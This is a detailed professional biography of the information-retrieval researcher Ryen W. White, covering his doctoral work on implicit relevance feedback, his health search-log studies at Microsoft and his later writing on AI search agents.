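# Ryen W. White: a professional biography, from information retrieval at Glasgow to research leadership at Microsoft

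## Doctoral research at Glasgow and the move to Maryland, 2001 to 2006

Ryen W. White, born in Scotland in 1979, is a computer scientist who studies how people search for information and how software can help them. He is now a vice president of applied science at Microsoft. According to his staff profile, *Ryen W. White*, he leads the applied science organization for OneDrive and SharePoint, the company's file-storage and document-sharing services.

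White's field is information retrieval, which studies how to find items in a large collection, such as a newspaper archive or the Web, that answer a person's need. Usually a person types a few words, called the query, and the system compares them with the documents and returns a ranked list. The results depend heavily on the query, and good queries are hard to write. People search because they lack some piece of knowledge, so they often cannot say what a useful document would contain or which words its author would have used.

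Relevance feedback is a method for improving a poor query. The searcher marks useful results, and the system adds words to the query that are common in the marked documents and rare in the others, then searches again. Implicit feedback works without requiring marks, because the system infers what a searcher finds useful from behaviour, such as what the searcher views. Much research of this kind also uses search logs, which record the queries people type into a search engine and the results they click.

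### The problem of the thesis

White completed his doctorate at the University of Glasgow in three years, finishing in October 2004. His thesis, *Implicit Feedback for Interactive Information Retrieval*, later won a British Computer Society dissertation award. In the acknowledgements, White (2004) thanks his three supervisors, Joemon Jose, Ian Ruthven and C. J. "Keith" van Rijsbergen. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public body, funded the doctorate, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh added a travel scholarship.

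Web searchers, most of them untrained, wrote short queries and rarely looked past the first page of results. Relevance feedback improved such queries in experiments without live users, but it did much worse with live users. Earlier studies had found that people said they wanted feedback features but then did not use them. Marking documents is extra work and interrupts the search, and searchers have to give a yes-or-no judgment on a long page that may contain only one useful paragraph.

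Implicit feedback also had problems. Researchers had tried using reading time, scrolling, saving and printing as signs of interest, but reading time varies with the person, the task and how well the reader already knows the topic. People also save documents for reasons unrelated to relevance. White therefore ignored what people did inside documents and studied what they did on the results page, which he redesigned so that there was more behaviour to observe. The method depends on one assumption, that searchers will try to view information related to their needs.

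### From a relevance path to a new query

The redesigned page shows a list of sentences from the top-ranked documents, chosen largely for how well they match the query, next to the usual list of titles. When a searcher follows up a top-ranking sentence, the page highlights the title of its source document. Resting the pointer on the title brings up a four-sentence summary, and an arrow beside each summary sentence shows it with the sentences around it in the original. The searcher can open the full document with one click at any point. White calls a route from one piece of text to another within the same document a relevance path. It can have one to six steps and does not have to start at a sentence.

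The model first decides how much each step should count. For step *i* of a path of *N* steps, the confidence is

c(i) = 1/2^i + 1/(N × 2^N)

The first part halves at every step. Those halves add up to slightly less than one, and the second part shares the missing amount equally among the steps. On a path of three steps the weights come to 0.542, 0.292 and 0.167. Early steps get the most because the opening piece of text drew the searcher in, whereas later steps may reflect curiosity or a wish to check. (An earlier model by Iain Campbell and van Rijsbergen, from which White took the idea of inferring interest from a person's route, did the reverse and favoured whatever the person had looked at most recently.)

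The model then multiplies this confidence by a measure of how well the text represents its document. Each word in the document, except common ones such as "the", has a weight that grows with its frequency, and the weights sum to one. A sentence's score is the total weight of the different words it contains. If the opening sentence of a three-step path scores 0.2, the model multiplies that by its confidence of 0.542 to get about 0.11. A short title full of the document's main words can outscore a longer but vaguer passage.

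Next comes the revision of beliefs about which words matter. Standard Bayesian updating treats evidence as certain once someone has observed it, and a glance at a summary is hardly certain evidence of anything. White turned to a rule by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey for evidence that shifts a belief without settling it, and he explains it with Jeffrey's own example. A person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Beforehand the person gives a probability of 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet; afterwards the figures are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The chance that the cloth will sell is 0.40 if it is green, 0.40 if it is blue and 0.80 if it is violet. Jeffrey's rule holds those three chances fixed and applies the new beliefs about colour:

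- Before: 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.56
- After: 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.42

So the belief that the cloth will sell falls from 0.56 to 0.42. (The thesis misprints the second result as .0485.) If the person had seen the cloth in daylight and become sure of one colour, the rule would give the same answer as ordinary Bayesian updating.

In the search model, the uncertain evidence is the path. Each word in the top-ranked documents starts with a probability of relevance based on how often it occurs there. When a path ends, the model compares the word's frequency in each piece of text viewed, in the whole path and in the top-ranked documents, then revises the probability using the step weights described above. Because the probabilities must sum to one, those of words the searcher never saw gradually fall. In a worked example with ten words, the probability of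 a word that appeared in two of the three texts viewed rose from 0.11 to 0.15. The order of the evidence affects the result, which is usually awkward in a theory of belief but suits White, because a sentence that starts a path should count for more than the same sentence seen later.

The words with the highest probabilities then expand or replace the original query. A second component decides what to do with the new query. Unlike older relevance feedback, which assumed that a person's need stays the same throughout a search, this component tries to detect changes in the need. It measures the correlation between the current word probabilities and those recorded just after the searcher's last query. A correlation below 0.30 suggests a new topic, so the system searches the Web again. Between 0.30 and 0.55 it reorders the documents it already has, between 0.55 and 0.80 it reorders only the sentences,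 and above 0.80 it does nothing. If the correlation is not statistically significant, the system takes the next milder action. White set these boundaries only by trying out searches and judging the results himself.

### The simulation

Before testing the method with people, White tested the word-choosing part with a program that simulated a searcher. The collection held 90,257 articles from the *San Jose Mercury News*, with 50 search topics and relevance judgements from TREC, a long-running programme of shared retrieval tests. For each topic, the program retrieved 30 documents and followed paths through them. Seven topics had no relevant document among the 30, so tests that needed relevant text could use only the other 43.

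White compared six models. One used Jeffrey's rule. Another, the Binary Voting Model, gave each type of text a fixed weight based on its typical length and let it "vote" for the words it contained. Three used an established word-weighting formula, wpq. One of these applied it to whole documents, another to whole paths, and the third to the steps of a path, giving the most weight to the latest steps. The sixth model chose words at random. After each path, the model added six terms to the original query and searched again. White measured average precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) across eleven levels of recall (the share of relevant documents that are retrieved).

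The table gives White's reported percentage change in precision from the original query after 20 paths, averaged over ten runs. In the mixed condition, between 10% and 50% of the paths came from non-relevant documents.

| Model | Relevant paths only | Mixed paths | Non-relevant paths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule | +38.0 | +25.9 | −5.7 |
| Binary Voting | +34.6 | +23.6 | −8.6 |
| wpq, whole documents | +23.7 | +15.3 | −23.3 |
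| wpq, latest step favoured | +18.0 | +17.7 | −13.9 |
| wpq, whole paths | +13.4 | +13.1 | −16.7 |
| Random words | +4.2 | +7.1 | −17.6 |

Jeffrey's rule came first in the mixed condition, which is the most realistic, but its lead over Binary Voting was small. With relevant paths only, Binary Voting was ahead after the first path (28.4% against 24.1%) and fell behind by the fifth. Both models carry their word weights forward through the session, while the wpq models recalculate theirs each time. This difference may explain more of the advantage than the choice of Jeffrey's rule does. Most of the benefit came within about ten paths. The last column deserves little weight because its differences between models were not statistically significant.

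Even random words helped a little when the paths were relevant or mixed, because they came from text that already matched the query. The baseline was easy to beat because the original queries were short topic titles, and almost any sensible addition improves a short query.

The simulated searchers also behaved in line with the theory. They moved along paths in the permitted order and, in the mixed condition, spent at least half their time on relevant material. White saw the simulation as a way to choose a model for further testing, and he then tested the best-performing one with real users.

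### Forty-eight people and three systems

The main experiment tested how much of a search people are willing to hand over to the system. White recruited 48 people, mostly students and staff at Glasgow, half of them experienced searchers and half inexperienced. Each participant used three systems, all of which were built on Google and used Jeffrey's rule to choose words.

In the Checkbox system, people ticked the texts they found relevant, asked for a new query when they wanted one, edited it and decided what to do with it. The Recommendation system instead inferred relevance from what people viewed. After every five paths, it offered 20 possible query words and a suggested action, which people could take or ignore. The Automatic system gathered the same evidence but changed the query and acted on it without asking, though people could reverse this with an "undo" button.

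Each person did one 15-minute task on each system, and White rotated the order of systems and tasks so that practice would not favour any system. Participants then rated the systems on five-point scales, where lower scores were better. For ease of conveying what was relevant, the two systems that monitored users' behaviour scored 1.88 (Automatic) and 1.94 (Recommendation), against 2.46 for Checkbox, which had users tick relevant items themselves. The logs also showed that inexperienced users followed about five complete paths on average with Checkbox, compared with more than seven with each of the other systems. White suggests that they spent time deciding what to mark when they could have been searching.

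Searchers felt differently about the query. They were most comfortable with how Recommendation chose query words, with an average score of 2.04, compared with 2.71 for Checkbox and 2.92 for Automatic. The order was the same for the choice of search strategy, meaning whether to search again or reorder the results, with averages of 1.99, 2.22 and 2.78. Searchers also felt less in control with Automatic, which scored 3.13 against 1.97 for Checkbox, and the undo button did not make up for this. White concluded that searchers will let a system judge relevance but want to make the final decision on queries and strategy, preferably with suggestions to choose from.

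The ratings support this fairly well, although people rated the same method of collecting relevance evidence 2.07 for effectiveness in Recommendation and 2.67 in Automatic. Irritation at how Automatic used the evidence seems to have affected their ratings of how it collected it, so the scores for individual features partly reflect opinions of the whole system. Participants saw no significant difference in the quality of the information the three systems found, so better search results do not explain the preference. Inexperienced people did feel more successful with Recommendation, but the differences in perceived success were not significant for experienced people.

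Such an experiment can establish only a limited amount about searching in ordinary life. The tasks were simulated, with participants imagining themselves in short scenarios on topics such as dust allergies at work, petrol prices or art galleries in Rome. It helps that White let people pick among six topics and that most chose by interest. But the answers had no consequences for them, and a person's wish for control may well depend on how serious the consequences of a bad search would be. White thought 15 minutes was too short for different kinds of task to produce different behaviour. The participants were also young, with an average age under 23, and nearly half had or were pursuing a qualification related to computing.

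### Maryland and exploratory search

After Glasgow, White took a research post at the University of Maryland. Dated records place his stay between October 2004, when he submitted his thesis, and 2007, when a paper by White, Drucker and colleagues (2007) in *Proceedings of the ACM SIGCHI 2007 Workshop on Exploratory Search and HCI* gave his affiliation as Microsoft Research. In June 2005, Maryland's Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory hosted a workshop at the university, and White co-wrote its report. The work he published from this period is as much about interface design as retrieval.

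Its subject was exploratory search, in which people search to learn about or investigate a topic without a clear goal at the start. Someone who wants to understand Roman baroque painting before a visit to Rome, for example, does not know which names to type, learns them from the first results, and comes back with other questions. No single document is enough, and it is not obvious when the search is over. By contrast, someone looking up a gallery's opening hours knows what the answer will look like and can stop on finding it. In their book *Exploratory Search*, White and Roth describe the exploratory searcher's problem as open-ended, persistent and multifaceted, and the search process as opportunistic and iterative.

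The thesis had already come close to this. It cites Andrei Broder's classification of Web searches, in which only about a quarter aim at a particular site, the kind of search that commercial engines served best, and more than half seek information on a topic. It also treats a person's need as changing during a search. But its remedy was still a better query, and its simulation measured success against a fixed list of relevant documents. Neither suits a person who is searching to find out what to ask. A system may retrieve excellent documents for such a person without helping them make sense of what they read.

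The June 2005 workshop addressed the interface side of the problem. Its report, *Exploratory search interfaces: categorization, clustering and beyond* (White, Kules and Bederson, 2005), appeared in *SIGIR Forum*, the newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on information retrieval (SIGIR). Categorization and clustering are two ways of giving a searcher an overview. Categorization files results under existing headings, and clustering groups them by similarity. Either can show a newcomer how a subject is organized, which a ranked list does not show.

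The meeting drew people from information seeking, information retrieval, human-computer interaction and information visualization, fields that often published separately. The following May, Search Engine Watch's *Building Better Search Interfaces* (2006), a short trade press notice, described the same problem as the researchers, that a simple search box gives little help to people who don't know much about their subject.

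By then the discussions at Maryland had led to a special section in the April 2006 issue of the monthly magazine *Communications of the ACM*. White wrote its introduction, *Supporting Exploratory Search*, with Bill Kules, Steven Drucker and m.c. schraefel. They present the section as a collection of perspectives and future visions from several research communities, and list its recurring themes as interactive search and browsing, user needs, user models, visualization and dynamic workspaces. Gary Marchionini contributed an article whose subtitle, "From finding to understanding", fairly summarizes the change the group wanted. The section proposed an agenda without testing it, and the term was still new enough for the introduction to refer to "what is becoming known as" exploratory search.

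White continued to work on exploratory search after he left Maryland. In 2007 he organized a workshop on the subject at the main conference on human-computer interaction, together with Marti Hearst of Berkeley, Drucker, schraefel and Marchionini. The announcement, *Exploratory Search and HCI*, listed both the design and the evaluation of interfaces as topics for discussion. In their preface, White and colleagues describe exploratory search as a shift from matching queries with documents towards guidance at every stage of the search.

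## Search logs, health research and Microsoft Health, 2006 to 2017

White moved from Maryland to Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington, in 2006. Microsoft's *Research Activities* lists him as a researcher until 2012, a senior researcher until 2015 and a principal researcher from then on. By 2012 he belonged to the lab's Context, Learning, and User Experience for Search group, according to Microsoft's *SIGIR Paper Aims to Understand Use of the Web for Diagnosis*. Technology from his research went into the Bing search engine, Internet Explorer, Xbox and other Microsoft products.

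### From the laboratory to the log

For his thesis, White had 48 people try his systems and asked them what they thought. At Microsoft he could study records of millions of people using ordinary search engines for their own purposes. An entry in a search log typically holds the query, the clicks, the time and an anonymous identifier for the browser, so a researcher can follow one browser for months.

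Samples this large make rare events visible. Probably nobody in a group of 48 will develop a particular rare cancer during a study, but White and two colleagues later found about a thousand people among several million who seemed to have developed one. Logs also avoid some of the problems of asking people about themselves. White and Horvitz (2008) pointed out in *Cyberchondria* that questionnaires and interviews often come after the event and depend on people's own accounts, which may be biased.

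Researchers using search logs cannot ask the searchers why they did what they did. Someone who looks up headaches and then brain tumours may be frightened, but may also be a student writing an essay or a person whose sister is ill. In his thesis, White had also inferred people's interests from their behaviour, but there he could check his inferences against what they told him. The identifier in the logs is also unreliable, because a family sharing one computer looks like a single searcher and a person with two computers looks like two.

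White did much of his health research with Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft specialist in artificial intelligence who has a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford.

### Cyberchondria

Their first large study was about people who search for a common symptom and end up reading about a rare, serious disease. Muscle twitches, for example, are usually harmless, but a search can lead to pages about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves. White and Horvitz (2009) called this cyberchondria, a word they credited to the popular press. They defined it as the unfounded escalation of concern about common symptoms after reading search results and other material on the Web.

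White and Horvitz suspected that the Web misleads people about how likely each explanation for a symptom is. A search engine ranks pages mainly by how well they suit the query, and a disease that rarely causes headaches can still appear on many pages about headaches. A reader who treats the ranking as a diagnosis will overestimate the danger. To examine this, they collected a sample of 40 million Web pages and counted how often headache, muscle twitches and chest pain each appeared with their most likely harmless explanations and how often with serious but unlikely ones. They left out cases with a negation within five words of the symptom. They made the same counts in the top 100 results from Microsoft's general search engine and from its specialist health site.

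The second part of the study used logs from people who had agreed to share them. Digital Health's *Better search* reported that just over 8,700 users searched for one of the chosen terms and that around 5% of them escalated. They either added words such as "chronic" or "fatal" or went on to look for more serious conditions. Escalation was linked to how much medical content people viewed, alarming language on the pages they visited and their tendency to expect the worst. Some people returned to the serious illness in later sessions, even in the middle of other tasks, which White and Horvitz took as a sign of lasting worry.

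They also surveyed 515 people about their health searches. The respondents were Microsoft employees, according to Search Engine Land's *Cyberchondria*, so they were a poor sample of the public.

White and Horvitz acknowledged that the logs did not show whether anyone had become more anxious, what a doctor had told the searcher, or who was already prone to health worries. A person already afraid of ALS might search for it whatever the results page contained. White and Horvitz therefore widened their definition to include heightened attention to serious illness, which a log can record. This makes the finding easier to support, but weaker as evidence of anxiety. The 5% measures how often searches moved on to serious illness, and some of those searchers may have been only curious.

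As a remedy, they suggested that search engines estimate how likely each disorder is, given the symptoms a person types. In 2012 they analyzed three months of data from 170,000 people who had agreed to let a browser toolbar record their searches. They built statistical models to predict when someone would go from searching for a symptom to searching for a condition, and studied how earlier health concerns affected later searches.

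### Beliefs and biases

Health searches can also mislead people by reassuring them. In *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), presented at the SIGIR conference, White studied what happens when people seek or receive information that is far from the truth. He combined search logs, a survey that asked people to recall earlier searches, and human judges' labels for a Web search engine's results and their captions, the short extracts under each link.

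White's research showed that search engines favour pages reporting that a medical treatment helps, even when the evidence for it is inconclusive or negative. Search logs alone could not have established this, because they record which pages people click on, and checking whether those pages are right requires a separate judgement of the medical evidence.

The two lines of work found that people searching online may come away too worried about the cause of a headache but too hopeful about a treatment they are considering. In both cases, the results can be relevant to the query and still give a poor idea of the odds.

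### Drug side effects

White and Horvitz next asked whether search logs could reveal something about illness itself. The idea came up in a campfire conversation at a Stanford retreat between Horvitz and the Stanford researchers Russ Altman and Nigam Shah. Google had recently released Flu Trends, which tracked influenza through search terms, and the three wondered whether searches might also reveal drug side effects.

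Regulators learn about many side effects only after a drug is on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies on health professionals, patients and drug companies to notice and report suspected reactions. In 2013 White, Horvitz and their Stanford colleagues showed that search queries could signal drug interactions that raise blood sugar. A broader test in 2014 used 18 months of logs from more than 80 million users of a Microsoft browser add-on, which recorded searches on Google, Yahoo! and Bing.

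The method compares each person's searches before and after their first search for a drug. If three people look up a drug, and together they make three searches about stomach bleeding or its symptoms beforehand and nine afterwards, the ratio is 3, which suggests a link. Comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of differences in age or general health.

People read about a drug's side effects and then look them up out of curiosity, so the researchers ignored searches made between the first and last query for the drug and in the following seven days. They also left out an equal period before the first query. They counted searches in the 60 days on either side of this gap. They also removed people who seemed to be health professionals, about 9% of those who had searched for the drugs.

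They tested the method on 325 drug-condition pairs, of which 136 were accepted side effects and 189 were false leads. The conditions were acute kidney failure, acute liver injury, heart attack and bleeding in the upper digestive tract. The score was the chance that the method would rank a randomly chosen real side effect above a randomly chosen false lead, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1.

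| Source of evidence | Average score |
|---|---|
| FDA reports | 0.81 |
| Search logs | 0.83 |
| Both combined | 0.86 |

The difference between the logs and the FDA reports was not statistically significant, but the gain from combining them was. The researchers described this gain as a 19% improvement in accuracy. That figure is the share of the remaining error that the combination removed, averaged over the four conditions, so the score itself rose by less than the figure might suggest. The gain was greatest for kidney failure, while for digestive bleeding the combination did slightly worse than the logs alone.

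These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the seven-day and 60-day periods because those worked best on the same four conditions. The side effects in the test were also already public knowledge, so publicity may have prompted some of the searches, and the researchers acknowledged that the method could perform worse on unknown side effects. To check the effect of publicity, they examined the pages that 1,000 searchers had visited during the ignored period. Only 1.4% of those who later searched for a condition or symptom had already seen a page that mentioned it.

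### Screening for pancreatic cancer

Unlike the drug safety research, which needed only patterns across many people, the next project tried to identify individuals who might be seriously ill. Pancreatic cancer was a good candidate because its early symptoms, such as back pain, itching and weight loss, are vague, and doctors often find it too late to treat it well. It can progress from the first stage to the last in little more than a year.

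*Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs* (Paparrizos, White and Horvitz, 2016) used Bing logs from English-speaking users in the United States between October 2013 and May 2015. John Paparrizos was a doctoral student at Columbia University and a former Microsoft intern. The researchers had no medical records, so they looked for people who had typed something like "I was just diagnosed with pancreatic cancer". They found 3,203 such people. The 1,072 who had earlier searched for at least one relevant symptom became the positive cases. The negative cases were 3,025,046 people who had searched for the symptoms but never for pancreatic cancer.

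The researchers then trained a statistical model to tell the two groups apart, using only searches made at least a week before the diagnosis query. The most useful sign was the number of different symptoms a person had looked up. The order of the searches also mattered. A search for back pain alone counted against cancer, since back pain is common and usually has another cause, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin or eyes counted in favour of it.

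The model found between 5% and 15% of the positive cases while wrongly flagging between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people without the disease. Keeping that error rate low matters because, with a rare disease, even a small rate produces many false alarms. This makes finding at most 15% of cases a better result than it may seem.

The table assumes that a million people use such a system and that 100 of them have undiagnosed pancreatic cancer. It uses detection rates that the researchers measured one week before the diagnosis query, in a subgroup with long search histories.

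| False-positive rate | Cancers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 10 | 41% |

A false-positive rate of 1 in 100 would be respectable for many medical tests, but here it would alarm nearly 10,000 healthy people to find 36 sick ones. At its strictest setting, the study flagged 52 people correctly and 30 wrongly. That ratio is better than the one in the last row of the table, partly because cases were more common in the study's sample, at about 354 per million.

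Results also depended on what people had searched for. For people who had looked up high blood sugar, the strictest setting gave about 20 correct alerts to four false ones. For nausea or vomiting, it gave four correct alerts to about six false ones, and the researchers warned that in such cases the harms of an alert could outweigh its benefits. The ratio was much better for some risk factors, with alcoholism or obesity giving 20 to 30 correct alerts for each false one, but these figures are based on very few people.

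At the strictest setting, the model caught about 24 of the subgroup's 337 positive cases one week before the diagnosis query and about 22 of them 21 weeks before. Those five months could matter because the disease progresses so quickly. Even so, fewer than a quarter of patients diagnosed early enough for curative surgery survive five years, and the study could not show that an alert would lead anyone to earlier treatment.

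### Objections and later tests

The most serious objection is that nobody confirmed the diagnoses. A person might type a first-person query on behalf of a relative, and a patient who never typed one would not count as a case. Paparrizos and colleagues replied that later searches supported their labels. In the weeks after the diagnosis query, more than 40% of the positive group searched for treatments and more than 20% for related drugs, compared with 0.5% and 0.02% of the negative group at any time. Many of the positive cases therefore probably involved the disease. The difference between the groups is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the researchers had chosen the negative group for never having searched for pancreatic cancer.

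The sample is also unusual because it contains people who use Bing, search often, look up their symptoms and then enter a query saying they have been diagnosed. The main analysis left out people who had searched for pancreatic cancer without saying they had it, though a working system would have to deal with them. When the researchers added these people to a separate test set, the results were similar. When they also used them as negative examples in training, performance fell, possibly because some of them did have cancer.

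The researchers made no attempt to contact anyone and used anonymous logs, which protected searchers' privacy but made it impossible to check the diagnoses. A working service, however, would have to reach the person at risk. Microsoft's *How web search data might help diagnose serious illness earlier* (2016) reported the researchers' suggestion that people could opt in to alerts sent to them or their doctors. The company had no plans for a product.

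False alarms were especially awkward for White and Horvitz, who had spent years studying how search engines frighten people about rare diseases. They proposed that alerts should convey uncertainty, and that a system might give people a summary of their symptom searches to discuss with a doctor. "The goal is not to perform the diagnosis," White said. He wanted those at highest risk to see professionals who could make one. The paper called for clinical trials to test whether the model was useful in practice.

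White and Horvitz also applied the approach to lung cancer. A later project, *Clinically verified pre-screening for cancer using web search queries*, came closer to clinical validation. It used Bing advertisements to recruit people who suspected that they had lung, breast or colon cancer, and asked them to complete a clinically verified risk questionnaire. The researchers then compared the risk scores of the 201 people who agreed to take part with their past searches. A risk score is stronger evidence than a diagnosis guessed from a query, but it is still not a diagnosis. The volunteers also already suspected cancer, and the study did not test the pancreatic cancer model.

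### The Microsoft Health post

In 2015, before the cancer paper appeared, White joined Microsoft Health, the company's service for collecting and analysing fitness and health data, while remaining a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. The service worked with the Microsoft Band, a wristband that tracked exercise, heart rate and sleep. White led a team of applied researchers and developers who produced health-related insights and features for Microsoft Health, the Band, the voice assistant Cortana and other products. His own work there was on health data mining, machine learning and models of users. In 2016 he published *Interactions with Search Systems*, a book about how people and search software work together, which he had studied since Glasgow.

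In 2015 White took a post that Microsoft listed in about 2016 as "CTO, Health Intelligence". In its June 2016 article on the cancer study, the company called him chief technology officer for Microsoft Health.

Microsoft stopped selling the Band in 2016, after two versions. White moved to Cortana. His author page on Fifteen Eighty Four, the Cambridge University Press blog, dates from 2017 or later and describes him as the leader of Cortana Research.

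## Cortana, leadership at Microsoft Research Redmond and the move to OneDrive and SharePoint, 2017 to 2026

White headed applied science for Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, from March 2017 to May 2018. The dates come from Mesh, a contact-management service that compiles profiles of professionals. White's Microsoft staff page lists the role without dates.

An applied science team adapts or devises research methods for a particular product and judges them largely by whether the product improves. A research laboratory has more freedom to choose its questions and publishes much of what it finds. The division is loose at Microsoft, where White had put research into Bing while working for the lab and kept publishing while working on products.

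In February 2017, Cortana began suggesting reminders for promises it recognized in users' emails, such as "I will send you the report by Friday." VentureBeat's *Microsoft's Cortana can now remind you to keep your emailed promises* (2017) credited the underlying technology to a partnership with Microsoft Research. Though the feature came out shortly before White took charge, he worked on the same problem for years. In Microsoft's *Email overload*, he explained that keeping such promises helps people build a reputation and establish trust with colleagues.

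### Detecting finished tasks

A reminder doesn't help once the task is done, and a to-do list full of finished tasks is hard to use. An assistant can make tasks expire after a fixed time, but it may then drop one that the person still has to do.

By July 2019 White was a partner research manager in Microsoft Research's artificial intelligence organization. At that month's SIGIR conference in Paris, White, Awadallah and Sim (2019) proposed in *Task Completion Detection* that the assistant should automatically detect whether a task was finished. They used millions of promises from the emails of consenting Cortana users. For each promise, they took a time when Cortana might send a reminder and tried to determine whether the person had completed the task by then.

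Microsoft Research's *SIGIR 2019 Conference* (2019) describes some regular patterns in when people completed tasks. They finished sooner when the wording suggested high priority. They made promised phone calls quickly, took longer to send promised emails, and took longer still over anything they had promised to investigate. The chance that someone had kept a promise within two days also depended on whether those days fell on a weekend.

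The researchers trained deep learning models, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, to detect whether a task was complete. The models combined the time since the task began, its wording, the notifications, and the person's email and history. They were correct more than 80% of the time.

How useful that is depends on what the assistant does with the prediction. Suppose that 1,000 reminders are due, 400 for finished tasks and 600 for unfinished ones, and that a model classifies 80% of each group correctly. If the assistant hides every reminder for a task classified as finished, people avoid 320 pointless interruptions but miss 120 reminders they needed. A missed reminder can easily do more harm than an unnecessary one. The researchers also suggested using the predictions to rank tasks, which is safer because an error only moves a task down the list.

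The study covered only promises made in email, and the researchers acknowledged that designers would have to work with users to learn how they would react if an assistant silently dropped reminders.

By 2019, White's work on supporting tasks extended well beyond Cortana. At a Microsoft summit for academics, *Task Intelligence* (White, Salim and colleagues, 2019) covered support for tasks in Bing, the company's to-do and project-planning applications, and its tools for software developers. It also described the Cortana Intelligence Institute, a joint project with RMIT University in Melbourne. A later tool, Smart To-Do, scanned a person's outgoing emails and wrote to-do items from them (Microsoft Research, *News & features*).

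### LEAP and the Redmond laboratory

According to Mesh, White became partner research director in October 2020, responsible for language, learning and privacy. In April 2022 he became general manager, leading the LEAP area (language, learning, audio and privacy). He became deputy lab director in January 2023.

Microsoft's pages confirm the positions but not the months. In July 2024 the company's page for the *Task Intelligence* talk gave his title as general manager and deputy lab director. Microsoft Research's *Ryen White posts*, however, describes him as a partner research director and the head of LEAP, and his staff page lists him as both partner research director and deputy lab director. He may therefore have been general manager and partner research director at the same time, and the change in April 2022 may have been smaller than the Mesh entry suggests.

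The head of a research area oversees several groups and mostly decides which lines of work to support, whom to hire and how to get results into products. According to Mesh, White oversaw six research groups, a data science team and engineering organizations. A deputy lab director shares responsibility for the whole laboratory. In that role, White sat in the lab's Office of Directors and worked on its culture, strategy and impact.

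### The 2023 keynote

White set out his view of where search was going in "Tasks, Copilots, and the Future of Search", a keynote at the 2023 SIGIR conference in Taipei. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft and Google were adding similar chat features to their search engines. White turned the talk into an article for *Communications of the ACM*, *Advancing the Search Frontier with AI Agents* (White, 2024).

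White starts with the tasks that lead people to search. Planning a holiday in Paris takes many queries, often over several days and on more than one device. He represents such a task as a tree, an idea taken from *Taking Search to Task* (Shah, White and colleagues, 2023). The overall goal, the holiday, is at the top. Its parts, such as finding somewhere to stay, are below it, and single actions, such as typing a query or clicking a result, are at the bottom.

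An ordinary search engine observes only the searcher's actions. It has to infer which goal they serve, what else that goal involves and what the person will do next. Search engines had long suggested queries, adapted results to a person's history and let people resume a search on another device. But the searcher still had to divide the goal into queries, read the results and put the findings together. White cites an estimate that half of all Web searches go unanswered, though it deserves some caution because it comes from Microsoft's announcement of its new AI-powered Bing.

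An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to act for a user, for example by searching, calling tools or completing a task. The traveller can describe the whole holiday to an agent in ordinary language, so the system receives the goal directly. The agent then writes queries, sends them to a search engine and uses the language model to compose an answer from the results, with links to its sources. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model current information without retraining and lets the reader check where a statement came from.

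White wanted agents to handle only some searches, because they were expensive to run and an ordinary search engine works well for people who know exactly what they want. He suggested that a system could choose between an agent and a search engine by estimating how hard a task is, for example from how often earlier searchers with similar tasks had to reword their queries.

In early 2024 he also estimated informally that creating something was hard for a person and easy for an agent, and that the reverse was true of verifying it. This is a problem because an agent can then produce answers faster than it can check them.

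The article discusses four main risks. One is hallucination, in which language models generate false or nonsensical statements. Retrieval reduces these errors, but search engines rank results for human readers, and White thought it an open question whether the same ranking suits a model. Another risk is bias, which models pick up from their training data and can reinforce by learning from text that other models generated. An agent may also favour answers that agree with what the searcher already believes, a danger White knew from his research on health searches.

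His third concern is that ready-made answers may deprive people of learning. Exploratory search takes effort, but people learn from the reading it requires. White proposed that agents should recognize when someone is trying to learn, and should respond with explanations and material to study.

The last is control. People in White's doctoral experiment had wanted to choose their own queries. An agent takes over the queries and writes the answer, although it gives people more say over the goal. White did not know whether searchers would accept this trade-off, and called for user studies to find out. He argued that agents should work with people by default and take control only with permission.

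The article is a research agenda and reports no experiment of its own. White also worked for Microsoft, which was selling agents under the name Copilot, and this may have encouraged his optimism about their benefits. His concerns about learning and control have firmer support from decades of research on how people search.

Some of his proposals extended his earliest work. He suggested that agents could learn from signs in a conversation, such as a user's thanks, much as his doctoral system had learned from what people viewed. He and four colleagues later wrote about applying this idea to Copilot in "Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)", published by Microsoft Research. He also proposed using language models to simulate searchers, and cited the simulations from his Glasgow years as a forerunner.

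### AutoGen, WHAM and action engines

White's Microsoft staff page lists three examples of recent work in LEAP, including AutoGen, software for building systems in which several AI agents solve a task by exchanging messages. One agent might write a program while another runs it and reports the errors, with a person stepping in when needed. White thought such systems could help with search because some agents could gather material from different sources while others criticized the draft answer or offered alternatives for a person to choose from.

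WHAM, short for World and Human Action Model, generates video-game play. It models both the game's world and the players' actions. White calls its purpose "gameplay ideation", which means helping game designers try out ideas. The research appeared in *Nature* in February 2025.

White led the area in which this work took place, but he is low on the author lists of both papers. Microsoft lists him 11th of 13 authors on the AutoGen paper, which appeared at a conference in 2024, and 19th of 22 on the WHAM paper. In computer science, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher in charge. The first and last authors are Qingyun Wu and Chi Wang for AutoGen, and Anssi Kanervisto and Katja Hofmann for WHAM. White's 2024 article cites a 2023 version of the AutoGen paper with ten authors, not including him. Author order is a rough guide to contribution,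 but nothing here suggests that White invented either system.

He had a larger part in the third example, as second of six authors, after Nath. *From Search Engines to Action Engines*, published in the June 2025 issue of *Computer*, describes a progression from search results to AI-generated answers and then to systems that complete tasks. For the Paris holiday, a search engine lists hotels, an answer engine recommends one, and an action engine would book it.

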